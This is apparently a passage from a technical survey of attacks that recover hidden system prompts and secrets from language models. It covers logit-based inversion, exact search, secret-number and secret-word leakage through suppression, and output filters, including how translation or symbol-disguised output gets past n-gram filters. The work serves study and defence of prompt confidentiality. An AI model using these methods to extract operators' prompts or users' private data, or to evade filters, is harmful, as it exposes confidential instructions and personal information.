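The rise from 17% to 60% reported in the abstract is for the programming requests. The 17% is the score for output2prompt, which uses only text, so part of the rise comes from giving the attacker probabilities as well. On the same requests, an inverter trained on 16 steps went from 23% to 57% when Nazir and colleagues gave it 32 steps at test time, with no further training.

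The third row shows that unfamiliar prompts can be harder to recover, even though the prompts in the second row weren't in the training data either. Llama 3 Instruct, a newer target, was also harder. With 32 steps, PILS recovered 33% of the held-out instructions from it and 5% of the prompts in the third row.

PILS also transfers poorly between models. The inverter trained on Llama 2 7B Chat had a token F1 of 84 on that model but 38 on Mistral 7B, where output2prompt reached 61. Nazir and colleagues suggest that an inverter trained on probabilities learns quirks of one model, while one trained on text has to learn something more general.

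The attack can still take hundreds of thousands of queries. If finding each probability through the logit bias takes ten queries, finding 4,600 probabilities takes 46,000 queries per step, or about 736,000 for 16 steps. Removing the logit bias setting blocks this route but also takes the setting away from legitimate users.

### Exact search with SODA

An inverter's guess may be wrong, and the attacker can't always tell. Someone who has the model's weights can test a guess by running it through the model. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) built a search called SODA (Sparse One-hot Discrete Adam) on this idea.

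SODA starts with an equal mixture of all possible tokens at each position of the input. It runs the mixture through the model, measures how far the resulting probabilities are from the observed ones, and adjusts the mixture to reduce the distance. After each adjustment, it takes the token with the most weight at each position and checks whether that text reproduces the output exactly. When the search gets stuck, it restarts from random values. The attacker has to know the length of the input or try each length in turn.

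Most tests used TinyStories-33M, a very small model trained on children's stories. From the full probabilities of one output token, SODA recovered 79.5% of random sequences of one to ten tokens and 95.7% of story fragments of the same lengths. The next-best existing method recovered 19.7% of the random sequences. When SODA found an input that matched the probabilities, it was always the original.

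SODA's main limit is input length. On TinyStories-33M, it recovered every random sequence of three tokens but only 13.6% of those with ten. On Qwen-2.5-3B, the largest model tested, it recovered 42% at five tokens and none at ten. The longest input SODA recovered was a 17-token line from a children's story, found with 100 parallel starts. This was one of a set of examples, and SODA does not usually recover inputs of that length. In a separate test on 5,000 texts of 15 to 24 tokens that contained invented personal data, it recovered none in full.

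SODA usually can't find these prompts in the time allowed, but the output contains enough information to recover them in principle. Skapars and colleagues cite a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) that different inputs give a model different hidden states. TinyStories-33M has a hidden state of 768 numbers, which at 16 bits each could hold over 12,000 bits, while ten random tokens from its vocabulary carry about 156.

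Skapars and colleagues also varied how much of the output the attacker sees. The table gives the percentage of random inputs of one to three tokens that SODA recovered in 1,000 search steps.

| Seen for each output token | 1 output token | 10 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token alone | 0.7 | 9.1 | 16.7 |
| Score of the likeliest token | 1.6 | 26.1 | 69.0 |
| Scores of the five likeliest | 19.5 | 66.7 | 87.5 |
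| All scores | 99.9 | 98.0 | 94.1 |

In the last row, recovery falls as the attacker sees more output. Extra output can't reduce the attacker's information, so the search must have become harder.

The first row shows a similar gap between the information in the output and how much of the input was recovered. With one output token of text, 98% of the inputs that SODA reported as matches were wrong, because many inputs lead to the same first word. With 50 tokens, none were wrong. Fifty tokens therefore seem to be enough to identify an input this short, at least in the cases SODA solved, but SODA found only 16.5% of the inputs.

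### Ordinary answers alone

Many chatbots return only text, so methods that need only text are the greater concern for system prompts. Because text carries less information than token probabilities, output2prompt combines about 64 answers per hidden prompt. Its inverter processes each answer separately and joins the results before guessing the prompt. Processing the answers together would need memory that grows with the square of their total length, so separating 64 answers cuts the memory needed by a factor of up to 64. Separating them loses little because the answers are mostly independent of one another.

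Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, use the target model as part of the inverter. Their invariant latent space hypothesis is that a model that can turn prompts into answers already holds much of what it needs to recover prompts from answers. Simply feeding the answer back to the model works badly, so they train a small encoder to convert the answers into vectors that the model can read in place of words. The unchanged model then writes out the prompt. The encoder first learns to give similar vectors to different answers from the same prompt, and then learns from pairs of answers and prompts. The method matched output2prompt with 20% to 30% of the training data.

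The attacker needs the target model's weights for this. Ye and colleagues argue that this requirement is realistic because companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team run public services on models whose weights anyone can download.

*PTP*, short for previous-token prediction (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, July 2026), describes a method that needs neither weights nor multiple answers. The attacker has the target continue from each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary, reverses every continuation, and trains a new model on the reversed text, so that it learns to predict what came before a passage. The attacker then trains this model further on 400 real prompts and the target's answers to them. Given a new answer, the model writes the prompt backwards from the end. One pass over the vocabulary generates 38 million tokens and took about an hour on one A100 processor.

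| Method | What the attacker needs | Answers per hidden prompt | User prompts recovered exactly | System prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| output2prompt | Queries to the model, 30,000 training prompts | About 64 | 4% to 21% | 0% |
| Ye and colleagues | The model's weights, 15,000 training prompts | 1 for user prompts, 8 for system prompts | 10% | 0.4% |
| PTP | Queries to the model, its tokenizer, 400 training prompts | 1 | Unclear | Not tested |

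The two figures for output2prompt on user prompts come from different tests. Nazir and colleagues measured 21% on held-out instructions. Ye and colleagues measured 4% across eight datasets, with the attacker seeing a single answer. That setting suits their own method better than it suits output2prompt, which is designed to combine dozens of answers.

In PTP's main result, Suhail and colleagues report an "exact" score of 64.8 and a token F1 of 63.6 on 100 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, when the target is the small model Qwen3-0.6B. The "exact" score can't be the percentage of prompts copied exactly, because each exact copy has a token F1 of 100 and the average F1 would then be at least 64.8. The score probably counts individual tokens in the right position, in which case nobody has published the share of whole prompts that PTP recovers.

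PTP scored much higher on BLEU than output2prompt trained further on the same 400 prompts (63 against 41), but slightly lower on ROUGE-L and on both measures of meaning. When the recovered prompts were sent back to the model, PTP's also produced answers closer to the originals, with a BLEU of 65 against 34. That matters to an attacker who wants a working copy of a prompt rather than its text. However, the training prompts were only about 25 to 30 tokens long, and the answers often repeated the prompts' key words. PTP's BLEU also fell to 17 when the answers came from Llama 2 7B instead of Qwen.

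### Why system prompts are harder to invert

Nazir and colleagues tried PILS on two public collections of system prompts, one of role descriptions and one from OpenAI's GPT Store. Even with 64 steps of probabilities from Llama 2 Chat, its token F1 was 38 and 34 respectively, compared with 89 on held-out instructions. Further training on 50 examples from each collection raised the scores to 51 and 44. Nazir and colleagues give no exact-match rate.

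Ye and colleagues do give one for their method, which is two prompts out of 500. Yet a language model that judged the same reconstructions gave them an average of 94 out of 100, compared with 79 for output2prompt. These results suggest that the attack recovers a system prompt's purpose but not its wording.

The score of 94 is probably too optimistic for real applications. GPT-3.5 wrote all the system prompts in that test from descriptions of custom GPTs, and the inverter had trained on 15,000 others from the same source, so it could learn in advance what such prompts usually contain. Similarly, with Llama 2 Chat as the target, output2prompt had a BLEU score of 21 on these synthetic prompts after training on prompts of this kind, but 3 and 6 on the two public collections.

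Nazir and colleagues attribute the difficulty to training that discourages models from revealing system messages, while Ye and colleagues point to the length and complexity of the prompts. Length alone could explain much of the drop in exact matches. If an inverter got each token right 99% of the time, independently, it would recover 78% of 25-token prompts but only 5% of 300-token ones. Comparing recovery of the same text from the system prompt and from the user's message could separate the two explanations, but neither paper reports such an experiment.

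For system prompts, asking the model still takes much less effort than inversion when it works. Morris and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both report that their adversarial queries recovered no system prompt exactly from Llama 2 7B Chat. But Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, who used far more queries and a looser test of an exact match, recovered most short task instructions from the same model. Morris and colleagues had also told the model not to disclose its prompt. Inversion therefore mainly threatens prompts whose owners have already made them hard to extract by asking.

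### Bits for the wording and bits for the meaning

Let $M$ stand for what a prompt tells the model to do, leaving aside how its author phrased it. The prompt $P$ determines $M$, so its entropy splits into two parts:

$$H(P)=H(M)+H(P\mid M).$$

The second part is the uncertainty about the wording that remains once the meaning is known. Suppose a prompt has 300 bits of entropy, 60 for its rules and 240 for its phrasing. If each answer leaks 3 bits and the attacker wants a 95% chance of success, Fano's inequality implies that recovering the full text takes at least 95 answers. Recovering the rules alone takes at least 19, assuming all possible sets of rules are equally likely.

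The real difference is probably larger, because ordinary answers mostly reflect the content of the rules rather than their wording. A chatbot told to refund orders "under fifty dollars" will treat customers nearly the same as one told "below 50 USD", but their token probabilities will differ slightly, as in the synonym experiment. This would explain why attackers who can see probabilities recover many prompts word for word, while those with only text tend to recover a paraphrase.

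Predictable prompts also need fewer bits, because the inverter can guess much of the text. Skapars and colleagues trained the same text-only inverter on different kinds of inputs, all one to ten tokens long, and gave it 25 tokens of the model's output. It recovered 0.5% of random sequences, 14.5% of fragments from Reddit comments and 29.4% of fragments from children's stories. A random API key inside a prompt is therefore harder to recover, since no inverter can guess it from context.

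### Text only, at temperature zero

Morris and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the "only foolproof way" to protect a prompt was to return only text and set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures, an attacker can estimate the token probabilities by repeating a query many times and counting how often each token appears.

Morris and colleagues' own attack contradicts this advice. Their binary search with a logit bias uses only text, and it works best at temperature zero, when the reply changes at an exact threshold. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that an attacker could "trivially reconstruct" the probabilities from such deterministic output. The advice makes sense only if the provider also removes the logit bias.

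Skapars and colleagues conclude that hiding the probabilities is effective but doesn't fully prevent inversion. At temperature zero, SODA recovered 16.7% of random inputs of up to three tokens from 100 tokens of output text. For inputs of up to ten tokens, it recovered 3.6% from 25 tokens of output text, compared with 79.5% from the full probabilities of a single output token.

Setting the temperature to zero adds less protection. The model's answers then have no random variation to obscure the prompt, so $H(R\mid P,q)$ is zero and any difference between two answers to the same query must come from a difference between the prompts. Ye and colleagues didn't test temperature zero, but in their tests, lowering the temperature from 2.0 to 0.5 raised the share of user prompts recovered exactly from 4.6% to 6.9%.

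Setting the temperature to zero stops an attacker from learning more by repeating a query. This would weaken output2prompt against a user prompt, where the attacker has only one query to repeat. But a system prompt affects the answer to every query, so the attacker can send different queries instead. Ye and colleagues used eight, with one answer to each. This kind of attack doesn't need randomness in the answers.

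## Secrets that shape answers without being stated

Inversion works because a chatbot's answers follow its instructions. Those answers can reveal information about an access code even if none of them uses the code and the model refuses to disclose it. They reveal nothing about the code only if the model would give them with the same probabilities whatever the code was, and an instruction to keep the code private can make those probabilities depend on it.

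Suppose a model lists random two-digit numbers from 00 to 99. It picks each with equal probability, except for its secret number, which it never writes. After 500 numbers, each of the other 99 has only a 0.6% chance of being absent. Slightly more than half the time, the secret is the only number missing, so a reader can identify it.

Words in a prompt can affect unrelated output even when the model isn't told to hide them. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024), Hila Gonen and colleagues called this effect semantic leakage and defined it as a stronger link in meaning between prompt and output than would occur in natural text. *Guilt by Association* (2026) found that the effect persists when the words describe a different person from the one the model is writing about. In one prompt, Henry likes koalas, and the model has to complete a sentence about Michael's favourite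 food.

### Random numbers in eight commercial models

To measure how much such traces reveal, Fairoze and colleagues put a secret random number, one, two, four or eight digits long, in the system prompts of eight commercial models. They told the models never to reveal or hint at it, and the models refused all 160 direct requests for a secret number. The researchers then sent ordinary queries, such as requests for lists of random numbers, tables of invented data and recipes. For most attacks, they drew 1,000 secrets of each length and collected ten answers per secret and query. They trained separate decoders for each model to predict the digits from the answers, and tested them on a tenth of the secrets.

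| Secret | Entropy | Best result | Information implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits | 6.6 bits | 100% exact (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Nearly all 6.6 bits |
| Four digits | 13.3 bits | 82% exact (Claude Opus 4.6) | At least 10.2 bits |
| Four digits | 13.3 bits | 44% exact (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | At least 4.9 bits |
| Eight digits | 26.6 bits | 41% of digits correct (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | At least 3.8 bits |

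The last column comes from Fano's inequality, in a slightly sharper form than the one given earlier. An attacker who names the right four-digit number 82% of the time has at most 0.68 bits of uncertainty about whether the guess is right. When the guess is wrong, 18% of the time, up to 13.3 bits remain, which adds 2.4 bits on average. The total remaining uncertainty is therefore at most 3.1 bits, so the answers must have leaked at least 10.2 bits. The table shows that the decoders recovered less of the longer numbers, but the eight-digit figure is also a minimum, so those numbers may not have leaked less.

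The 82% result came from an adaptive attack, which sent one request per digit and based each request on the digits already recovered. The four requests leaked an average of at least 2.5 bits each. With fixed requests, exact recovery on Claude Opus 4.6 was 44%. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, adapting the requests reduced recovery from 44% to 23%.

Limiting queries would do little against this attack, because the attacker trains the decoder through the public interface, using made-up secrets, and the operator of the target application sees only the last few requests. For the four-digit attack on Claude Opus 4.6, Fairoze and colleagues estimate the training at 200,000 queries and about $5,000. The attacker can then use the same decoder against every application that runs on that model.

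Two models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, leaked much less than the rest. At two digits, the best decoders for them still had 6.62 and 6.52 bits of uncertainty, respectively, out of the original 6.64, and the paper reports no leakage from either model at four digits or more. But it also reports that decoders got the first of eight digits right more than 30% of the time on seven of the eight models. Those seven must include Grok 4.1 Fast, so it apparently leaked something. xAI retired the model in May 2026, and the later experiments leave it out.

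### Data splits and best-case figures

For one- and two-digit numbers, every test number had also appeared in training, with different answers. The decoder could therefore have learned a separate pattern for each number. An attacker could do the same, since there are only 100 two-digit numbers, but the result doesn't show that the decoder would recognise an unseen number. In a later test on ten two-digit numbers kept out of training, a fixed decoder got 43% of the digits right on Claude Opus 4.6.

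The 82% result doesn't have this weakness, because the researchers split the data for the adaptive attack by value. For the fixed queries, only five of the 98 four-digit numbers in the test set had appeared in training, and none of the eight-digit ones had.

A second concern is that the headline figures are the best over 18 query templates, several decoders and different numbers of queries. Choosing the best by test score tends to overstate accuracy. If 100 configurations each guessed the first digit of 100 secrets at random, the best would typically get about 18 right, although the average would be 10. GPT-5.4 nano's best first-digit score on eight-digit secrets, 19%, could therefore be luck. Luck can't explain 82% exact recovery when the chance rate is 0.01%, and decoders trained on shuffled labels did barely better than guessing.

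The measured leak still depends heavily on the configuration. The 4.6 bits given earlier for two-digit secrets in Claude Opus 4.6 came from the best configuration. With a standard decoder, the average over three training runs was only about 2.5 bits. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.4 are 3.6 and 1.1 bits. Some of this difference is a real advantage to the attacker, who can also find the best query by practising on known secrets.

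### How avoiding a value marks it

Fairoze and colleagues propose suppression as the mechanism. A model with orders to protect a value writes it less often than it otherwise would, and a decoder learns to notice. They define suppression as

$$1-\frac{\text{rate at which the model writes the secret}}{\text{rate expected by chance}}.$$

Suppression is 1 if the model never writes the secret and 0 if it writes the secret as often as it would by chance. Claude Opus 4.6 had a suppression of 0.63 at two digits, so it wrote its secret about 37% as often as it would have by chance.

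The researchers tested the explanation by adding other, unprotected numbers to the context. If any number in the prompt left a trace, decoders would recover these too. The decoders recovered the unprotected numbers at about the chance rate of 1%, but recovered the protected number 38% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6 and 54% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though Gemini 3.1 Pro never wrote its protected number.

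These recovery rates are rough because each training run tested only ten numbers. When the secret was instead one line in a memory file about the user, surrounded by a biography full of other numbers, recovery fell to 3% on Claude Opus 4.6 and to chance on GPT-5.4, but stayed at 60% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A larger version with four-digit secrets tested about 993 numbers that the decoder had not seen. Even in the simplest context, exact recovery was only 1.4% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.3% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both rates are far above the 0.01% expected by chance, but a 1.4% recovery rate guarantees only that at least 0.08 bits leaked. The other numbers in the context may not fully explain why recovery was so much lower than the earlier 82%, since the attacks also differed.

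Across the eight models, suppression and leakage have a rank correlation of 0.95 (p = 0.0011). Most of that comes from the difference between leaky and resistant models. Among the three models this analysis treats as leaky, the correlation is 0.50, but three models are too few for a significant result. GPT-5.4 suppressed its secret more than Claude Opus 4.6 did (0.69 against 0.63) but leaked less. Both measures depend on which numbers a model writes, so some correlation is expected if the decoders use those numbers.

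Models are poor at choosing random numbers, which may make the avoidance easier to detect. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that its main test model chose 42 in 78% of 200 requests for a random number from 1 to 100. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls. If it avoided a secret 42 in the same way, three answers without 42 would be suspicious, because without the secret that would happen only 1% of the time. Avoidance of a number that the model almost never picks would be harder to detect.

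Refusals can also leak information about a secret. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues found that two of three models refused a harmless task more often when its text contained a fragment of the planted code.

### Stronger wording and further training

If suppression causes the leak, a more forceful instruction should make the secret easier to recover. Fairoze and colleagues trained decoders on answers given under the default instruction, then tested them on answers given under four others. The table shows the percentage of digits the decoders got right for two-digit secrets, where chance is 10%.

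| Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long formal policy | 64 | 62 | 68 |
| Strict rule, with the secret at the end | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| Default | 43 | 42 | 70 |
| One short sentence | 5 | 17 | 69 |
| Memory file marked confidential | 4 | 8 | 66 |

More emphatic wordings made the secret much easier to read on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while Gemini 3.1 Pro suppressed its secret under every wording. The results rest on ten held-out numbers and a single training run. The researchers didn't retrain the decoders, so some of the decline under casual wordings could come from the decoders' unfamiliarity with the new answers. A decoder that scores below 10%, worse than chance, may still be picking up a signal and misreading it. But the direct measurements support the explanation, since casual wordings caused almost no suppression.

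The team also looked at OLMo-3-32B-Think, an open-weight model whose developers publish versions from successive training stages. After general training on text, the decoders' remaining uncertainty about a two-digit secret was 2.91 bits. Fine-tuning on example answers lowered it by 0.98 bits. The next stage, training on pairs of better and worse answers, had little effect. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then lowered it by another 0.52 bits, to 1.37.

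The leak grew from 3.7 to 5.3 of the secret's 6.64 bits, so about 70% of the final leak was present before these later stages. A model not trained to follow instructions may leak partly by repeating the number it should hide, and suppression would not explain that part of the leak.

Later training also makes models' number choices more predictable, which could help a decoder. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found less uniform choices after instruction tuning in all 15 usable pairs of models before and after tuning. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), by Peter West and Christopher Potts, found that models with later training deviated from true randomness roughly ten times as much as base models.

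In the abstract of the number study, Fairoze and colleagues go further and claim that more capable models leak more. They rely on a correlation of −0.81 between a model's standing in user votes and the variety of the numbers it writes, but that variety is not a measure of leakage. They call the correlation only suggestive, because leaving out either of two models makes it insignificant.

### Secret words in stories

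Models also suppress secret words. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (May 2026), Ari Holtzman and Peter West gave seven models a secret word and told them to write a short story without mentioning it or hinting at it. They used 15 words, including "violin", "patience" and "invoice". The same model then read two stories and had to pick the one written with a given secret word, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. No story contained its secret word, but the themes often revealed it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given "violin", described a slender stringed instrument and a bow.

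In a second condition, the instruction was to avoid all themes and images connected with the word. Most models then scored well below 50%, because their stories moved so far from the secret that the reader chose the other text. In one story written to hide "patience", the hero smashes a plate and drives off at high speed.

A score far below 50% is as informative as one equally far above it, since an attacker can reverse every guess. When the secret is one of two equally likely options, an attacker who guesses correctly with probability $a$ has extracted at least $1-h(a)$ bits. The table lists this minimum beside the published scores.

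| Model | "Don't reveal": correct | Bits | "Actively hide": correct | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 0.26 | 26.7% | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 0.24 | 25.0% | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 0.23 | 47.5% | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 0.12 | 26.0% | 0.17 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 0.06 | 30.3% | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 0.01 | 21.0% | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 0.02 | 8.8% | 0.57 |

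GPT-5.4's score of 8.8% corresponds to a leak of about 0.57 bits per comparison, more than twice the leak at Llama 4's 79.3%, even though it looks like the best protection in the table. The stronger instruction increased the number of bits leaked for four of the seven models. The attacker must know to reverse the guesses, which they would learn by practising on stories with known words.

Reversing the reader's answers worked better than explaining the avoidance to it. When Holtzman and West told the reader to look for conspicuous absences, its score on GPT-5.4's stories rose from 8.8% to 42.9%, but a score of 42.9% corresponds to only 0.01 bits of leakage.

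An average over all words can also hide a leak. Under the ordinary instruction, GPT-5.4 scored 100% for "entropy" and 0% for "bracket". Both words leak completely, since reversing the guesses for "bracket" would identify the right story every time, but the two scores average 50%, which looks like no leak.

The stronger instruction did help against an attacker who has no list of candidate words. With up to 20 guesses, readers named the secret in 45 of 210 trials under the ordinary instruction and in only 2 of 210 under the stronger one. The same change in wording can make a secret harder to name outright but easier to pick from two options.

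Each model has fewer than 420 independent observations. Its 420 comparisons pair every word with every other, with each word as the target and in both orders, so they apparently come from only 15 stories. One unusual story would affect 56 comparisons, but the published significance tests treat all 420 as independent. Repeating the experiment with 15 randomly drawn nouns gave lower scores, between 60% and 70% for the four models that had scored highest.

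A better reader, however, can find more information in the same stories. Claude Opus 4.6 identified DeepSeek's stories 87% of the time, compared with 78% for DeepSeek itself. The stories therefore contained at least 0.43 bits per comparison, rather than the 0.23 estimated from DeepSeek's own accuracy.

Smaller models show both tendencies, avoiding a word while staying near its subject. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, told Llama-3.1-8B not to mention certain concepts. It never used the forbidden terms, which appeared in 10% of its texts without the instruction. But its texts were slightly closer in meaning (0.23 standard deviations) to the forbidden concept than texts written without any mention of it. The concept could also still be read from the model's internal state. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think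 of the White Bear*, likewise found that a prohibition can make a concept more accessible to a model, especially when the prohibition is followed by a long text or one on a related subject.

### Jokes, essays and decoys

The leak depended on how much freedom the task gave the model. In short jokes of about 12 words, every model scored between 46% and 55%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 (72%) and DeepSeek (70%), jokes with several paragraphs of setup leaked about as much as stories. Five-paragraph essays were nearly as long as the stories, but only Llama 4's revealed the secret. Holtzman and West suggest that the fixed structure of an essay leaves less room for the secret to influence the text.

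They attribute the result for short jokes to the models repeating the same few jokes. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets and the same joke about a library for the other four.

The readers had no training examples, so a score near 50% means only that they found nothing. The jokes may still have carried information. Without a secret, the same model told the library joke all 15 times, so a reader who knew this could have distinguished secret from no secret in 26 of 30 cases. However, the prompt without a secret was also worded differently, and the wording rather than the secret may have changed the joke.

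When the secret was a number, the pattern across tasks was nearly reversed. Lists of numbers leaked the most, and open-ended writing leaked almost nothing about two-digit secrets. A secret seems to leak most in tasks that call for the same kind of choice as the secret itself.

In another test, Fairoze and colleagues sent models 178 real user messages from a public collection, with a single secret digit in the context, and then deleted every digit from the answers. A decoder given only an embedding of the remaining text's meaning identified the secret digit in 61% of 80 tests on Claude Opus 4.6, which implies that at least 1.1 of the digit's 3.3 bits leaked. On GPT-5.4, a decoder based on response length identified the digit 41% of the time.

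Decoys moved some of the leak to a harmless word. Holtzman and West told the models to avoid thinking about the secret by concentrating on a second word. On Llama 4, readers identified the secret only 51% of the time but the decoy 71% of the time. Accuracy for the secret fell by 16 to 19 points on DeepSeek and Claude Opus 4.6, but the decoy didn't help on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Readers tried 75 times to name a secret word from a story with a decoy. They found the secret 12 times, the decoy 9 times, and never both in the same attempt. The researchers conclude that a model writes toward one idea at a time. This is weak evidence, because if the two outcomes were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance of no overlap.

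### Digits and single words as stand-ins for a system prompt

Random digits are useful for measurement because their entropy is known exactly. They resemble a PIN or an account number in a prompt. Ten bits is most of the information in a four-digit PIN, but less than 0.1% of the information in a 4,000-token system prompt, assuming about 3 bits per token. The results don't show that the rest of a prompt leaks in the same way, or that leakage grows in proportion to length.

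The attack on numbers also works only under conditions that many prompts don't meet. The attacker has to know how long the number is, and the possible values have to form a list that the decoder can learn. According to Fairoze and colleagues, the prompt must also single out the value as secret, because a general order to be discreet gives the model nothing specific to avoid. Their results with the memory file only partly support this. The file asked for confidentiality about everything in it, and the decoders could no longer read the secret on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but they still could on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

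A single-word secret has a meaning, as the contents of a system prompt do, but in a very short prompt little else influences the answer. Holtzman and West suggest that the other contents of a longer prompt might mask a secret's influence. The experiments with extra numbers support this for some models, but again not for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The closest test to a realistic prompt used personal facts in ordinary language. A decoder read routine texts by Claude Opus 4.6, such as emails, and guessed which of 15 facts about one user had been in the context. It detected 64% of those that were present and wrongly reported 32% of those that were absent. A judge that looked only for explicit mentions detected 8%, with false alarms on 2%. If each fact has even odds of being present, the decoder gained about 0.07 bits per fact. It learned only whether a fact was there and had to know the candidates in advance.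 (In a separate test with adversarial queries, the researchers recovered complete nine-digit Social Security numbers from agents in 52 of 70 trials on Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.)

Unlike these secrets, many instructions in a system prompt are ones the model has to act on. Removing suppression would help protect names, codes and unused facts, but a rule such as a refund limit would still show in the decisions it governs.

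## Restricting and filtering the output

A system prompt has to influence the model's answers, but a developer can limit what reaches the user. The simplest way is to return only the text of the answer.

Hiding token probabilities blocks the most precise inversion attacks, which depend on them. Some services hide only some of the probabilities. *PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) reports that OpenAI's interface returned the five most likely tokens at each step. In the exact-search experiment, the scores of the five most likely tokens were enough to recover two thirds of very short inputs. Hiding the model's reasoning removes any parts of the prompt it contains, and attackers in Kaneko and Baldwin's tests needed far fewer queries when they could see the reasoning. But neither measure stops a model from repeating its prompt in the answer.

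### Short and fixed-format replies

A fixed output format limits how much each reply can leak, whatever the attacker asks. If a service can return only one of four labels, each reply reveals at most 2 bits. By Fano's inequality, recovering a 300-bit prompt with 95% probability then takes at least 142 queries. A single reply could still reveal whether the prompt contains a particular safety exception. Few chatbots can work with only four labels, though. Jiang and colleagues describe format limits as useful in specific applications but too dependent on the setting to compare with a general defence.

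Limiting the length of free text protects much less. At 3 bits per token, a 50-token reply can carry 150 bits, half the information in a 100-token prompt. An attacker can ask for the rest in later messages, and 80 such replies could hold an entire 4,000-token prompt. A 16-character key fits into almost any reply. In the experiments described earlier, short jokes revealed almost nothing about secret words to readers, but this was probably because the models kept telling the same few jokes.

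### Filters that look for overlap

An overlap filter compares each reply with the system prompt and blocks any that match it too closely. One common version looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. A 5-gram filter blocks any reply that contains five consecutive words of the prompt.

If the prompt is "Refund orders under fifty dollars without asking a manager", such a filter would pass "Purchases below 50 USD: return the money, no supervisor approval needed", which reveals the rule. It would block "We refund orders under fifty dollars", which a customer may need to know.

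Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito tested a filter that returned an empty reply whenever the model's output shared a 5-gram with its prompt. The filter reduced extraction to 0% on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model when attacks made the model repeat its prompt word for word. They then had models disguise the output by putting a symbol between the words or applying a simple letter cipher.

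The disguised attacks recovered almost nothing from Alpaca-7B, but an average of 35% of prompts from Vicuna 33B and 72% from Llama-2-chat-70B, compared with 95% from the Llama model without a filter. The filter was the same for all three models, so the difference came from how well each could disguise its output when asked. Most successes used the symbols, because none of the models could apply the cipher reliably. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito expect filters to become less effective as models become more capable.

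Translation works for the same reason, since an English prompt and its Japanese translation share almost no words. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito extracted what appeared to be Bing Chat's system prompt in Japanese, while the same request in English failed. They inferred that the service had a filter for verbatim copies. *PSM* also lists translation and paraphrase as weaknesses of exact-match and n-gram filters.

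Embedding filters are meant to match meaning instead of words. They block a reply if its embedding similarity to the prompt exceeds a threshold. How well this works depends on the embedding model. Jiang and colleagues used one trained mainly on English, so a French copy of an English prompt looked unrelated to the original. Six of their 16 adversarial queries asked for a translation.

A multilingual embedding model should catch more translations, but it could still miss short secrets. The vector represents the whole reply, so one rule or key in a long answer about something else may barely change the similarity score.

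### A 2026 test with no recorded leaks

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, report a perfect result for an overlap filter. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, a system prompt with three credentials, five general instructions and a persona name, and switched off Google's safety filters. A separate attacker running on the same model wrote ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds, developing the ones that had leaked most. The filter blocked any reply that contained substrings of the system prompt. Alone or combined with other defences, it allowed no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks. (The description of six runs with 5,000 attacks each implies 30,000.)

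The scoring method made this result almost inevitable. A reply counted as a leak only if it contained a credential, the persona name or at least seven consecutive words of the prompt, and the filter blocks those same replies. A paraphrased or encoded leak would have passed the filter and scored zero, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The attacker also used this score to select attacks, so the selection didn't favour encoded leaks.

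When Deep and colleagues removed the filter but kept the other defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks caused a leak. None of these leaks scored above 0.10, and a single credential was worth 0.30, so none included a credential. They don't report how often the filter blocked answers to ordinary queries. Six of the seven researchers work at Swept AI, which sells this kind of security testing.

Exact matching does suit credentials. It would have blocked every disclosure that Zoppi Serpa and colleagues recorded in their study of planted codes, because they counted only exact copies. But an attacker who noticed the blocks could ask for an encoded copy. Deep and colleagues also recommend keeping credentials out of prompts wherever possible, which removes this risk.

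A filter that stops most leaks can fail against repeated attempts. In *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the theft of skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent loads for particular kinds of task. Their defences, including an output filter, substantially reduced leakage. The researchers consider this insufficient because attackers can easily make many attempts and one success exposes the whole skill. Their benchmark has 120 automatically generated attacks. If a filter had a 99% chance of stopping each attack independently, there would be a 70% chance that at least one of the 120 succeeded.

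### How PromptKeeper detects and replaces a leak

PromptKeeper tests how predictable a reply is instead of looking for shared words. When a model recites its prompt, each token is easy to predict for anyone who has the prompt. For a reply $r$ of $n$ tokens to a query $q$ under a system prompt $p$, PromptKeeper calculates the mean log-likelihood,

$$M(r;p,q)=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln\Pr(r_t\mid p,q,r_1,\dots,r_{t-1}).$$

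The model computes these probabilities as it writes, so the test needs no extra run.

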